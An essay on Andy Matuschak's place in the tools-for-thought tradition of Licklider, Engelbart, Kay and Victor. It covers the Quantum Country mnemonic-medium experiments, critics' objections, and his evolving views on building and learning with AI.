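# Andy Matuschak's place in the intelligence-augmentation tradition of Licklider, Engelbart, Kay and Bret Victor

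## What Licklider, Engelbart, Kay and Victor each proposed

Andy Matuschak is an independent researcher who designs user interfaces meant to expand what people can think and do. He previously helped build iOS, Apple's phone operating system, and led research and development at Khan Academy, an online teaching non-profit. He now funds his work through crowdfunding on Patreon. He describes his goal on his website as "transformative tools for thought". Four earlier designers, J. C. R. Licklider, Douglas Engelbart, Alan Kay and Bret Victor, developed many of the ideas behind such tools.

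A tool for thought is a notation, device or environment that changes what its users can think. Writing and numerals are old examples, and the spreadsheet is a recent one. Licklider, Engelbart, Kay and Victor wanted computers to be tools for thought too. Their shared aim is called intelligence augmentation, which means using tools, methods and training to make people better able to understand and solve hard problems. Automation, by contrast, has a machine do a task in place of a person, whether or not the person understands the result. For example, a program that plots a researcher's data so that she can see a pattern augments her, while a program that issues a decision from the same data automates part of her job, and she may learn nothing from it.

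### Licklider's partnership

Licklider was an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. In 1957 he found no study of how people in technical jobs spend their thinking time, so he kept a log of his own work through the spring and summer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures into comparable form, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

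The 85 per cent is a rough estimate. Licklider tracked only himself, admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and cut the record-keeping short because it was becoming the main thing he did. He also noticed that, to an embarrassing extent, he was choosing problems by whether the clerical work was feasible, more than by his intellectual ability.

Computers in 1960 were little help with this because they could solve only problems that someone had fully formulated beforehand. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle that way. The commander formulates his problem today and works with a programmer tomorrow. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, and he gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers that only suggest a tactic to simulate. Licklider wanted the computer to help earlier, while the person was still working out the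 question, and to respond quickly enough to keep up with thought.

Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations that no program covered. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, run simulations and plot the results in whatever form the person requested. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status." Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other to reproduce and feed.

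Licklider distinguished symbiosis from automation. In the large control systems of his day, engineers had tried to automate everything and left people to do whatever the machines could not. The remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", and he did not count such systems as symbiotic.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the brain at most of what people considered theirs alone, and he conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much significant military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned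 that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The 1980 date was much too early, but his case did not depend on it, because he was recommending augmentation for a period of unknown length. He even qualified his statement that people would set the goals, adding "at least in the early years".

### Engelbart's system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, cited Licklider's paper. But as the programmer Kragen Sitaker (2018) points out in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, he gave far more space to the memex, a desk-sized personal library of linked documents that Vannevar Bush had imagined in 1945. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and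 solve a complex problem. He meant a whole way of working, in which people use hunches and trial and error alongside formal methods and electronic equipment, rather than "isolated clever tricks".

Engelbart held that people in any modern society already have a good deal of augmentation, which he sorted into four kinds. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language covers the concepts and symbols a person thinks with. Methodology is the procedures a person uses to organise work, and training makes the person skilled enough to use the other three. Engelbart called the whole system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He argued that improving this system leaves the person's native intelligence unchanged, and that the amplified intelligence belongs to the system.

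One of Engelbart's examples was an imaginary writing machine that prints each character with a hidden code, so that a writer can sweep a pen-shaped reader over an old draft and have the machine retype the passage. A writer who can copy text easily can also put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them later, and so manage more complicated notes and plans. A small change to a basic operation makes new methods practical, and those methods in turn make other small changes worth having. Michael Nielsen (2015), a researcher who later collaborated with Matuschak, gave the present-day example of Scrivener in his slides on Engelbart's report. This writing program separates research notes from the draft, which changes how its users go about a whole book. Nielsen also objected that Engelbart treats problem solving as the handling of symbols, when a committed person with bad tools often achieves more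 than an uncommitted person with excellent ones.

Engelbart went further and proposed that how people physically manipulate symbols affects their language and their capacity for intellectual work. To test the idea, his group made writing harder by tying a pencil to a brick, then timed how long it took to write the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Means of writing | Time for the sentence |
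|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary pencil | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 seconds |

The writer could hurry only by writing larger, and a second attempt tired the hand and arm. Engelbart then asked what would have become of a civilisation that had nothing handier to write with. He suggested that people would have kept records differently, which would have changed commerce and government. Long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments would have taken so much effort that many people would not have attempted them. The timings measure only how long it took to write one sentence. Engelbart's extension of this result to different concepts and a different society is a thought experiment, and he claimed no more for it than "a little intuitive substantiation".

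Engelbart's research plan followed from the idea of a system. He recommended starting with four to six programmers who would build tools to improve their own programming and use each tool immediately to build the next. He called this a "regenerative feature", and it later became known as bootstrapping. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought that real gains would be obvious without them, and that the group should bring in more science only if a year or so passed without obvious gains. This let the group work quickly, but it also meant that they would do little to measure how much more capable they had become.

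In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated its work, including hyperlinked documents and collaboration over a network, at an event popularly known as the Mother of All Demos (Doug Engelbart Institute, *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*). Engelbart had expected gains in intellectual effectiveness comparable to the gains in travel since the horse and the sailing boat. Looking at his own working day half a century later, Sitaker found that online reference works and easy revision of text came closest. He saw nothing like the report's "augmented" architect, whose computer warns him that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Sitaker also thought the scheme neglected training, since Engelbart did not explain who would provide it or where. A fictional user in the report types 180 words a minute on a keyboard played in chords, though anecdotally,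 users of the real device did not get much above 50.

### Kay's medium

Alan Kay joined the ARPA research community as a graduate student in 1966 and began work on a desktop computer for engineers. His direction changed after he visited a school in Lexington, Massachusetts, where the mathematician Seymour Papert and his colleagues were teaching children to program in LOGO, a language they had designed for learning mathematical thinking. In *Afterword*, an essay written some forty years later, Kay recalls deciding on the flight home that children should not have to sit at a desk to use a computer. In 1968 he drew a cartoon of the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer with a wireless connection, showing a girl and a boy using the machines to learn physics through a game they had programmed themselves. He also built a cardboard model with room for lead pellets, so he could try different weights.

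The same visit turned Kay against the word "tool". People at ARPA usually compared computers to tools or vehicles, metaphors that suit an adult who already has a job to do. Kay thought what he had seen in the classroom was more like the printing press. People who learned to read printed books came to hold their own opinions about religion and government, not just do their old tasks faster, and more of them could expect to learn. Kay drew on the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that the important thing about a medium is what people become by growing fluent in it. Engelbart spoke of augmenting the intellect, and Kay wanted to add its "early shaping".

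Media also differ in the ideas they can convey. Kay liked McLuhan's remark that you can argue about many things with stained-glass windows, but democracy is not one of them. A computer can simulate any existing medium and support others that paper cannot, so Kay called it a metamedium. Writers throughout this tradition use the term "dynamic medium" for a medium whose contents compute and respond.

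*Personal Dynamic Media*, a 1977 paper by Kay and his colleague Adele Goldberg at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, describes an "interim Dynabook", a self-contained computer with a sharp display, a keyboard and a mouse. It ran Smalltalk, a programming language their group had created, and more than 200 people had used it, including pupils at a local junior high school. Kay and Goldberg wanted it to respond like a flute, since no player would accept a second's delay between blowing a note and hearing it. A twelve-year-old girl who had never programmed before built her own painting program without having seen theirs, and later taught a Smalltalk class. A decision theorist built a working model of a hospital in which numbered patients moved between departments and queued wherever staff were short. He could see from the screen that the emergency department needed more people.

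The system's designers chose these examples and reported the children's enthusiasm from their own observation. The examples show that some twelve-year-olds could write serious programs. They don't show whether children who grew up with such a medium would think better than most adults do, which was Kay's larger hope.

### Victor's shared space

Bret Victor, a designer who once prototyped interfaces at Apple, asked what the dynamic medium should be made of. In his 2013 talk *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*, he demonstrated prototype tools for scientists and engineers that display a system's behaviour as its designer changes it. In *The Humane Representation of Thought*, Victor (2014) argued more broadly that ideas depend on representations, the physical forms that thoughts take in the world. For example, in 1786, when people put trade figures in tables, William Playfair drew England's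 as a kind of map, with time running from left to right and money from bottom to top. Readers already knew how to understand maps, so they could use that ability to interpret the data.

Playfair's printed chart is static. Victor's example of a dynamic representation is a conversation about how an aeroplane wing produces lift. Today one person describes the airflow in words, perhaps with a sketch, and the other has to imagine the rest. In the medium Victor wants, the speaker would improvise a working model of the wing within seconds, and both people could explore it together and inspect the facts behind it. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to make such models as fast as people talk.

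Victor's case against screens is that people understand things in many ways and screens support few of them. A musician can read a score, hear the piece, feel it through the hands on an instrument and sense where in the room the other players are. Print favoured reading visual symbols and neglected the rest, and Victor thinks computers have made this worse. A book at least has weight, a shelf gives knowledge a location, and a pen can move freely between words and drawings. A glass screen has nothing for the hand to feel and fills a small part of the view, and a keyboard encourages people to type symbols. Victor's moral objection is that this is like keeping a dog in a cage for life. He also had a practical argument for listeners unmoved by the moral one: a person at a screen is like an eight-core processor running a program that uses only one core.

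Victor proposed moving computation from the screen into physical objects and rooms. A textbook on linear algebra might be a building that the reader walks through, with a chapter on each floor. He says explicitly that this is not virtual reality, since the objects would be solid.

Victor's argument has gaps, some of which he pointed out himself. He asserted that neglected abilities wither but cited no measurements. He could not say what an equation such as y = xⁿ would look like as an object one could feel. He also explained why people keep choosing screens. A molecular model on a screen is worse than a wooden one because nobody can hold it, but it moves, and "dynamic trumps everything". He offered the whole picture as a guide for work some forty years ahead.

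Dynamicland, the non-profit laboratory Victor later founded in Oakland, California, is an attempt to start on it with present equipment. Cameras and projectors hang above ordinary tables. People write programs that belong to sheets of paper and other objects, then run and combine the programs by moving the objects in view of everyone in the room. The underlying system is called Realtalk, and Matuschak has written an essay on what designers of other software might learn from it.

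### Partner, system, medium or place

Licklider saw the computer as a partner and divided the work according to what people and machines each did well in 1960. That division isn't fixed, so a more capable machine can take over more of the thinking, which is why he foresaw an end to the partnership.

Engelbart treats the computer as one component among several, so a better computer creates a need for better methods and new training. He was willing to let the computer lead. In one of his fictional scenes, a user asks for help defining a new concept, and the computer takes "the executive seat", asking him question after question. The user ends up with a definition he can study and take apart. By Engelbart's standard this is augmentation, because the user's comprehension has grown, even though the computer directed the process.

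The test for Kay's personal medium is harder, because it depends on what sort of thinker its owner becomes over years of use. A machine that supplied correct answers but left its owner no more fluent would presumably fail.

Victor shares Kay's concern with media but differs from him on ownership and form. The Dynabook belongs to one person, who carries it around, while Victor's computer is a place where people work together, attending to one another and to the things on the table. Victor named the Dynabook as a model for the kind of long-range vision he was offering, but its flat, notebook-sized screen is very close to what he means by the cage.

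## What Matuschak takes from them and what he changes

Matuschak explains what he takes from the pioneers most fully in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, an essay he wrote with Michael Nielsen. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) start from Kay's hope that personal computers would change how a whole civilisation thinks. They admit that this sounds ludicrous, but reply that language and writing each did it. They are disappointed with what computers have done by comparison. By a "transformative" tool they mean one that changes the quality of people's thinking while requiring only a fairly small change in what they do.

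Matuschak and Nielsen accept Kay's argument that "medium" is a better word than "tool", but they keep "tools for thought" because people already use it. Adobe Illustrator, for example, is a drawing program that contains many separate tools. But a designer who spends her days in it is working in a medium, and the basic objects and actions its makers chose determine what she can express.

Matuschak and Nielsen reject reverence for a golden age. Engelbart, Kay and the others did amazing things, but they also made mistakes and lacked powerful ideas that people have today. Matuschak and Nielsen looked for such ideas, and for the reasons so few people were using them.

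### Why the work stalled

When an interviewer asked Engelbart in 2006 how much of his vision people had achieved, he joked that it was "about 2.8 percent." Matuschak and Nielsen think one cause is that companies invest too little in new interface ideas. Such ideas are close to what economists call public goods, because others can use them without paying for their creation. For example, Adobe spent heavily on developing Illustrator, while its rivals Sketch and Figma didn't have to pay for the original research. Sketch duplicated many of Illustrator's best features, and Figma then took customers from both programs.

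Video game companies do invent new interfaces, because a game earns most of its money in its first few months, before copying does much harm. But copying can still hurt them. The puzzle game Threes took more than a year to make, yet clones appeared within days, and a near-copy called 2048 became far more successful. A tool for thought cannot rely on quick sales, since people need years to master it. Patents help little, because a competitor can usually vary an idea enough to avoid them. Matuschak and Nielsen concede that "public good" is only approximately right, since copying costs something and the copiers made improvements of their own.

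This explains why companies hold back, but it doesn't apply to universities, which produce public goods all the time. In *Tools for thought*, Matuschak (2021) also criticizes academics for running elaborate studies of interfaces so sloppily made that few people would use them outside a study.

The other cause is that the field has no methods a newcomer can learn. A few extraordinary people, such as Engelbart, Kay and Victor, make progress in their own ways but can't easily pass on what they do. Matuschak and Nielsen say the field lacks a "praxis", a set of explicit core ideas from which new people could develop their own practice. They attribute this partly to funding, since companies see little return from the slow research that would produce such ideas. Matuschak himself turned to crowdfunding, which supported him from 2019. According to a later version of his home page, he has been on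 "para-academic leave" since late 2025, helping to make Pico, "a conservatory for human attention".

### Building as a way of finding out

Matuschak and Nielsen illustrate what ordinary design practice lacks by imagining a tax collector in ancient Rome who asks a designer for a better way to tabulate taxes. A good modern designer would interview mathematicians, watch people calculate, and improve Roman numerals a good deal. But she would not arrive at Hindu-Arabic numerals, because those depend on mathematical discoveries. A digit's value changes with its position, yet people use the same fact, 2 + 3 = 5, to add 72 to 83 and 27 to 38. Getting there from Roman numerals would take someone who was both a great mathematician and a great designer.

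They therefore recommend "insight through making". A team builds a system, learns something new about the system's subject from how people use it, and rebuilds the system accordingly. Matuschak gives the example of SuperMemo, the first computer program for spaced repetition, a method of testing a memory at growing intervals so that it lasts for months or years with little practice. Its author, Piotr Wozniak, started from nineteenth-century research on forgetting. Using the program led him to his own theories of forgetting, which he then used to improve the program.

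Engelbart's bootstrapping was also a loop, but he wanted it to produce better tools for the people taking part in it, whereas Matuschak and Nielsen want discoveries that are new to everybody. They also collected data early, while Engelbart was willing to postpone measurement.

Matuschak and Nielsen criticize Logo, the language that had inspired Kay, on the same grounds. Papert hoped that children would pick up mathematics in a "Mathland", as they might pick up French in France. Logo is supposed to express ideas from differential geometry, the mathematics of curved shapes, but Matuschak and Nielsen know of no professional in that field who uses it seriously. Logo's defenders answer that it has a low floor and a low ceiling, meaning that anyone can start and experts outgrow it. Matuschak and Nielsen ask how its creators could then know that it prepares anyone for the real subject. Nielsen,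 who worked for several years in a closely related field, has trouble seeing that it would help much.

Matuschak and Nielsen prefer the example of Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who was curious about how wealth spreads when people trade at random. He wrote a short simulation and published it with his explanation in a notebook, so that readers could change the code. In his model, the rules of trading mattered much more in the long run than who started rich. Readers can learn from the notebook, but Norvig wrote it because he wanted the answer. Matuschak and Nielsen conclude that good tools for thought mostly come from original work on serious problems by people who care about the result.

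This is a good test for a tool meant for mathematicians, but a weaker one for Logo, because a beginner's book can teach well even if no expert reads it. Judging whether Logo taught children mathematics would take evidence about the children, and Matuschak and Nielsen offer none. Their own introduction to quantum computing only partly passes the test. It addresses a question Nielsen wanted to answer, about what kinds of computer aliens would have, but they say their main purpose was to create a new medium.

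### Memory and emotion

Matuschak and Nielsen chose memory as their subject because psychologists already know a lot about it and existing media make little use of that knowledge. Many people find the choice unappealing because they want to understand ideas and can look up facts. Nielsen answers that his quantum mechanics students often believed they were stuck on something deep when they were really unsure of the basic notation, like someone trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words.

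The choice also draws on research on expertise. In the 1970s Herbert Simon and his collaborators found that chess masters recognise somewhere between 25,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces, and reason about them instead of single pieces. Matuschak and Nielsen think a memory system could plausibly help people acquire such patterns faster, but say this needs further study.

Matuschak and Nielsen's other correction is that tools for thought should engage people's emotions. They complain that people who build these tools have been "designing for Spock", the unemotional character in *Star Trek*, while film-makers and game designers plan an audience's emotions second by second. But emotional appeal alone doesn't ensure understanding. Grant Sanderson makes mathematics videos that viewers find beautiful, and one of them had drawn more than 1.2 million views, but he told Matuschak and Nielsen that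 he thinks only a small fraction of viewers take away much detailed understanding. They sketched a "mnemonic video" in which the narrator would ask viewers questions as part of the story. If it worked, it would combine the appeal of Sanderson's videos with lasting knowledge.

### His reading of Kay and Victor

In a 2021 essay, Matuschak asks what sort of activity work on intelligence augmentation is, and compares it to science, design, art and craft. He sees much of what drove Kay and Victor as artistic. He attributes much of Kay's work to an almost spiritual belief that young children's creative potential goes to waste. Kay proposed measuring progress in Sistine Chapel ceilings per lifetime rather than in correct answers.

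Victor wants to free computing from "little black rectangles". Matuschak thinks this is mainly because Victor finds it humane and beautiful for people to be in the world with their bodies and with each other, rather than because screens are small or using the whole body is more efficient. That fits Victor's own account, in which the practical argument was secondary. Matuschak recognises the same kind of yearning in his own work on Orbit, his later memory system, which he sees as an expression of how he wants to relate to knowledge.

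Matuschak still thinks design is the best model for making progress together. Designers can share patterns such as menus, copy and paste, and the spreadsheet's formula cell. But they have to work out each project anew, and "there are no formulas for creating new abstractions." This makes the praxis he and Nielsen hoped for in 2019 look harder to write down.

Matuschak differs from Victor in what he builds. Victor's lab, Dynamicland, has got rid of nearly all its laptops, while Matuschak's best-known project is a website that people read alone. He admires Dynamicland and took detailed working notes on its 2024 website. He liked a story about Victor putting off making a web page for days because he hated the coding, then realising with relief that he could lay it out with paper and tape. He also noted the lab's claim that its medium makes people prefer to study together, and asked why those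 people would be in the library in the first place.

A website is a very narrow medium by Victor's standards, but anyone with a browser can use it, and its makers can record what many readers remember.

### Quantum Country

The website, Quantum Country, is a free introduction to quantum computing that Matuschak and Nielsen released in 2019. It looks like an ordinary long essay, but every few minutes the text stops for a few short questions. The reader thinks of each answer, checks it, and marks whether she got it right. The first essay contains 112 questions. Matuschak and Nielsen call this form, a text with spaced-repetition questions built in, the mnemonic medium.

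A few days later the reader gets an email inviting her to a review session. In the 2019 schedule, a question she answered correctly while reading came back after five days. Further correct answers lengthened the gap to two weeks, then a month, and it reached four months after five successful reviews. A wrong answer moved the question back one step, for example from two weeks to five days. Most spaced-repetition programs leave people to write their own questions, and Nielsen had earlier argued that this was necessary. In Quantum Country an expert writes them, because few people have the skill to write good questions about abstract ideas.

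Matuschak and Nielsen measured "demonstrated retention", the longest a reader had gone between two reviews of a question and still answered it correctly. After six rounds, most readers' demonstrated retention totaled around 6,000 days across the 112 questions, or about 54 days per question. This took about 95 minutes of review, on top of roughly four hours of reading. Retention rose exponentially with each round, and they present this as the great advantage of the medium.

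The exponential growth in measured retention is less impressive than it looks. A reader can't show that she can remember something for two months until the schedule has a two-month gap, so the measure rises partly because the gaps between reviews get longer. Matuschak and Nielsen themselves wrote that if they had set the first gap at two months and readers had still remembered, the graph would have started high and shown no exponential growth.

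To find out what the reviews contribute, Matuschak and Nielsen compared two groups of readers on eight of the questions. Sixteen readers reviewed the questions as usual, and their accuracy rose from 89 to 96 per cent. Another 25 didn't see the questions again for two weeks, and their accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent. With the reported margins of error, the final scores are 93 to 99 per cent for the first group and 82 to 92 for the second, so the groups differ, but the ranges nearly overlap. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats each person's eight answers as independent. However, the second group was still practising related questions, which probably made the difference smaller.

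Matuschak (2024) reported a stronger experiment in the talk *How Might We Learn?*, which used nine questions from the first chapter to test three groups of readers about a month later.

| Practice before the test | Result after a month |
|---|---|
| None | Most readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30% missed the middle three, and about 15% missed the easiest three |
| While reading, with missed questions repeated the next day | Noticeably better, but many readers still missed some questions |
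| The same, plus one round a week after reading | At least 90% of readers answered each question correctly |

The extra round took less than a minute. It also helped the quarter of readers who had struggled most while reading. Most of them missed two thirds of the questions without practice, but they did quite well with the extra round.

### What the later data changed

Matuschak's own notes give a reason to doubt that this experiment measured how much people would forget, which is how he introduced it in the talk. *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal* describes a 2020 experiment that also withheld nine questions and is apparently the source of the talk's no-practice group. Readers who first saw the questions after five days got a median of five right, and those who first saw them after a month got six. If they had been forgetting steadily, the second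 group should have done worse. In a companion note, Matuschak concluded that the study seemed mainly to measure the effect of practice, not forgetting.

One explanation is that many readers never took in the answers to begin with. In *Reading comprehension*, Matuschak notes that people often struggle to remember details of a text because they never processed them. The extra minute of practice still helps, but some of the benefit may come from teaching readers what they missed. Matuschak came to describe his focus as an augmented book that would help people understand and use what they read, as well as remember it.

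Matuschak had a second surprise in 2021, when he tried much longer gaps between reviews. In *Quantum Country's high recall accuracy rates may mask forgetting because of cuing*, he reports that readers hardly got worse as the gaps grew. He suspected that the questions were giving away the answers. One asks for the product of the X matrix with itself, which is the identity matrix. A reader who remembers anything about X can guess that the result must be something special. He marked 48 of the 112 questions as free of such hints. Readers got 81 per cent of these right after a week and 76 per cent after two months, compared with 89 and 86 per cent for the rest. He called a drop of only five points on the unhinted questions "frankly unbelievable".

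Either way, the 2019 account needs changing. If people really forget this slowly, many of the scheduled reviews are unnecessary. If the questions don't detect forgetting, high scores don't mean that readers could recall the idea when they needed it.

That second possibility matters most for a tool meant to change how people think. Matuschak says that after seeing a question a few times, he may recognise its wording and answer without thinking. He also says he doesn't always see which piece of knowledge applies to a real problem. The best evidence that readers can use what they learn is still anecdotal. One reader expected to get lost ten minutes into a technical seminar on quantum computing but followed it for 40 or 45 minutes.

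The readers are also unusual in that they chose to study a difficult subject and kept returning to be tested. Six months after the launch, 195 of them had shown a month's retention on at least 80 per cent of the questions, which Matuschak and Nielsen called an extraordinary level of commitment. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, last updated in 2023, Matuschak saw strong evidence that people who complete the reviews remember what they read, moderate evidence that the reviews take little time, and only "emerging" evidence that people would remember much less without them. He had no evidence yet that the effect extends to other subjects.

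He has also criticised the design on grounds that Kay, whose pupils wrote their own programs, would recognise. In *The initial mnemonic medium is implicitly authoritarian in premise*, Matuschak objects that Quantum Country's readers must memorise all the author's key points in the author's form, and can't skip or delete any question. His later prototypes give readers more control.

### Bernstein's and Appleton's objections

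Mark Bernstein, who makes the note-taking program Tinderbox, thinks the 2019 essay sets the wrong standard. In a short response that shares the essay's title, he argues that not even Engelbart promised anything as transformative as language. He says an invention that powerful would carry humanity past the "singularity", the point after which superhuman minds take over, and that people might not like the result. He suggests aiming for something as transformative as bookkeeping or library shelving. He praises what the essay says about emotion and about developing tools alongside original creative work.

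Matuschak and Nielsen can partly accept this. They count Photoshop and the design program AutoCAD as transformative, and their Roman tax collector wanted better bookkeeping. Bernstein also accuses them of assuming the important work happens in big companies like Adobe, which is unfair, since they give much of the credit to small laboratories. His complaint about omissions is harder to answer. He lists people who spent years on such tools, including Ted Nelson and Catherine Marshall, and the essay doesn't discuss them. Leaving out decades of attempts makes Matuschak and Nielsen's claim that humanity "just hasn't really tried very hard yet" less convincing.

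Maggie Appleton, a designer trained in anthropology, credits the essay with helping to revive interest in the field, but thinks people in it focus too much on computers. In *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, Appleton lists a dozen tools for thought, mostly older than computing, including maps, the Socratic method and the songlines of Aboriginal Australians, who remember laws and geography through songs tied to paths across the land. Most of these are practices that people teach one another. In a later talk with the same title, Appleton applies the point to spaced repetition, saying that nobody can quite tell whether the app or the practice improves people's memory.

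The Quantum Country experiments don't settle this, because they compare readers who reviewed with readers who didn't. Isolating the software's contribution would require a third group that reviewed the same questions at the same intervals on paper cards. Matuschak and Nielsen can point out that the practice already existed and very few people managed to use it for abstract subjects. Quantum Country provides the questions and the reminders, so readers can benefit before they learn to write questions or schedule reviews themselves. Matuschak and Nielsen also reject the idea that a good memory system is just a review schedule, and they hope for a "widespread memory practice", which is close to what Appleton wants.

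In her talk, Appleton also suggests judging such software by a distinction she takes from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. Some artefacts, such as Google Maps, replace their users' thinking and leave them less capable when the artefact is gone. Others, such as a compass, teach a skill that users keep without the object. Quantum Country is closer to the compass, since its readers could still answer most of the questions after two months without seeing them. But a compass also teaches people to find their way in unfamiliar places, and Matuschak has yet to show that his readers can similarly apply what they remember to new problems.

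## How Matuschak thinks AI should be used

In 2019 Matuschak regarded AI as a rival field he had decided not to join. By 2026 he was working with it all day and telling other designers that it could free them to invent. In between, he set limits on what he would build with AI and how he would talk about it.

### 2019: working on something else

People often asked Matuschak and Nielsen why they didn't work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work, or on brain-computer interfaces. In their 2019 essay, they called it "plausible" that tools for thought would matter more than either field over the next few decades. They thought it "nearly certain" that extra work on tools for thought offered vastly greater benefit "at the margin", because the other two fields were already fashionable and well funded.

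Either claim could be true without the other. AGI could matter far more than any tool for thought, and one more researcher might still do more good in the neglected field. But the second possibility assumes that more researchers would lead to more progress there, and according to the same essay, the field has no methods a newcomer can learn.

Matuschak and Nielsen also distrusted the tech industry's preference for specific goals, a preference that favors AGI. They argued that the greatest tools for thought, such as language, came from open-ended exploration. In the longer term, they expected the three fields to merge or feed into one another. Nielsen and Shan Carter had already argued that discovering new tools for thought was among AI's most promising uses.

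### 2023: more slowly, and with limits

GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, shocked Matuschak. He judged that it could outperform a well-educated teenager at many short mental tasks, and he soon had more and more ideas for interfaces that used it. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) asked whether he should build them. He expected the coming decade's models to bring scientific breakthroughs, but also harm, plausibly more than any other invention in his lifetime. That makes it harder to argue that tools for thought will matter more than AI.

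Matuschak objected to the pace of AI development. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, a working note from the same spring, he wrote: "I want AGI. I just want it done more slowly". He added that doing it more carefully might also satisfy him. He usually welcomes new technology, including genome editing and nanotechnology, but he feared that AI would cause catastrophic change faster than civilisation could handle it. He was less worried about students cheating or people forming unhealthy relationships with AI, which he thought society could absorb. He also recognised that if he could have no part in designing systems that use these models, he might be "more or less giving up" his career.

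Matuschak said he wouldn't feel comfortable working directly on AI capabilities. He found it harder to decide about designing applications. One person told him that he wasn't important enough to speed anything up, and he agreed about his direct effect. But young designers look up to him, startups copy his work, and the copies attract investors. He relies on this copying because he needs other people to turn his research into products. He therefore decided not to publish or deploy an AI system unless he thought it likely to bring significant social benefit. He would also avoid hype, emphasise the underlying design over the AI, and be reluctant to appear as a featured guest at AI events.

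Matuschak considered a rule that would permit any highly beneficial AI interface in a low-risk field such as reading, but he thought people would probably lose jobs at an unprecedented rate if everyone followed it. He also thought a ban on inventing anything that displaces jobs would be too strict, since it would have prohibited the steam engine. In his view, how much people suffer depends on how fast the change comes, whether they can move into the new jobs, and what support they get meanwhile. He wasn't confident about any of this, so he ruled out AI applications likely to displace jobs directly until safety nets looked much stronger or something else eased his concern. He accepted that this excluded self-driving cars, despite the number of people who die in road accidents. He suggested taxing the vehicles to fund pensions and programs for displaced drivers.

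Matuschak concluded that he would not give up AI entirely. He considered his planned reading interface acceptable "for now, with numerous caveats". He would find some way to let the public take part in deciding whether to release it, and would withdraw it if they decided against it. He resolved to stop AI work altogether if he believed it was corroding him morally. He called these commitments tentative and said they were for himself, although he thought every technologist should consider the problem carefully. They leave a lot to his judgment, since he decides what counts as a significant benefit.

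### 2024: what is still worth learning

Matuschak (2024), in *What's worth learning if we have AGI?*, looked for work that people could never completely hand over, however capable AI became. When he asked GPT-4 to translate a program from JavaScript into Python, he had to know both languages to find its mistakes. He regards that need as temporary, because GPT-4 had all the information required and a better model would translate the program correctly. But a composer writing a cello concerto discovers what she wants by trying out themes and hearing how they work together, so if she hands over the process she will get a different piece.

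Matuschak thinks the same is true of much software design, architecture and city planning, where a large part of the work is finding out what the problem is. People in these fields will need what he calls taste: a stock of ideas and techniques, a sense of what each would do, and the ability to judge the result. Someone who has AI solve every problem from start to finish may never develop that taste.

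Matuschak's boundary should last longer than Licklider's because it depends on people not knowing in advance what they want. But it reserves less work for people than it first seems to. He concedes that AI should in principle be able to match a doctor's diagnosis, and he places architecture somewhere in the middle, since a building must solve practical problems as well as express its designer's preferences.

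His other reason for learning is political. If few people understand the systems that everyone depends on, power can concentrate in their hands. He returned to this in *What kinds of learning will be valuable in a world with powerful AI?*, a working note last updated in November 2025. At the time, the best model scored 92 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while people with PhDs scored 65 per cent in their own fields. Matuschak asked how anyone could develop judgment without knowing anything. He considered whether people could keep a small area of knowledge for themselves, perhaps by studying the Great Books, and leave the rest to machines. He worried that they would lose control over technical matters just as more power came to depend on such matters.

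### Sam learns signal processing

In his May 2024 talk, Matuschak used a fictional software engineer named Sam to show how AI might help someone learn. Sam is bored at work and fascinated by brain-computer interfaces, but can't follow the research papers. The system that helps Sam is a design concept, and Matuschak has not tested it with learners.

The AI runs on Sam's computer and, with permission, reads old coursework, work projects and browsing history. Sam wants to reproduce the data analysis in a paper, but its code was never released, so Sam decides to build an open-source version. The AI can see the paper, the code and the notes that came with the data, so it can explain an unfamiliar line of code by linking to the sentence in the notes that the line depends on.

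Sam then has to reduce the number of samples in a signal. The AI makes an interactive figure from Sam's data, and Sam sees some peaks vanish as the sampling rate falls. When Sam reaches band-pass filters, which keep some frequencies and remove others, short chat answers are no longer enough. The AI suggests a thousand-page textbook and marks several routes through it. A 25-page route covers what the filters do, and longer ones cover the mathematics and how to build them. Notes connect each part to Sam's project. Matuschak prefers this to generating a new book for each reader, because people in a field need texts they have all read.

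Afterwards, Sam answers practice questions about the project while waiting for the bus. The wording of the questions changes and gets harder over time. Matuschak wants the variety to keep Sam from answering by rote, a problem he had with ordinary memory systems. The AI also points Sam to a local meetup, where Sam meets a scientist who works in the field.

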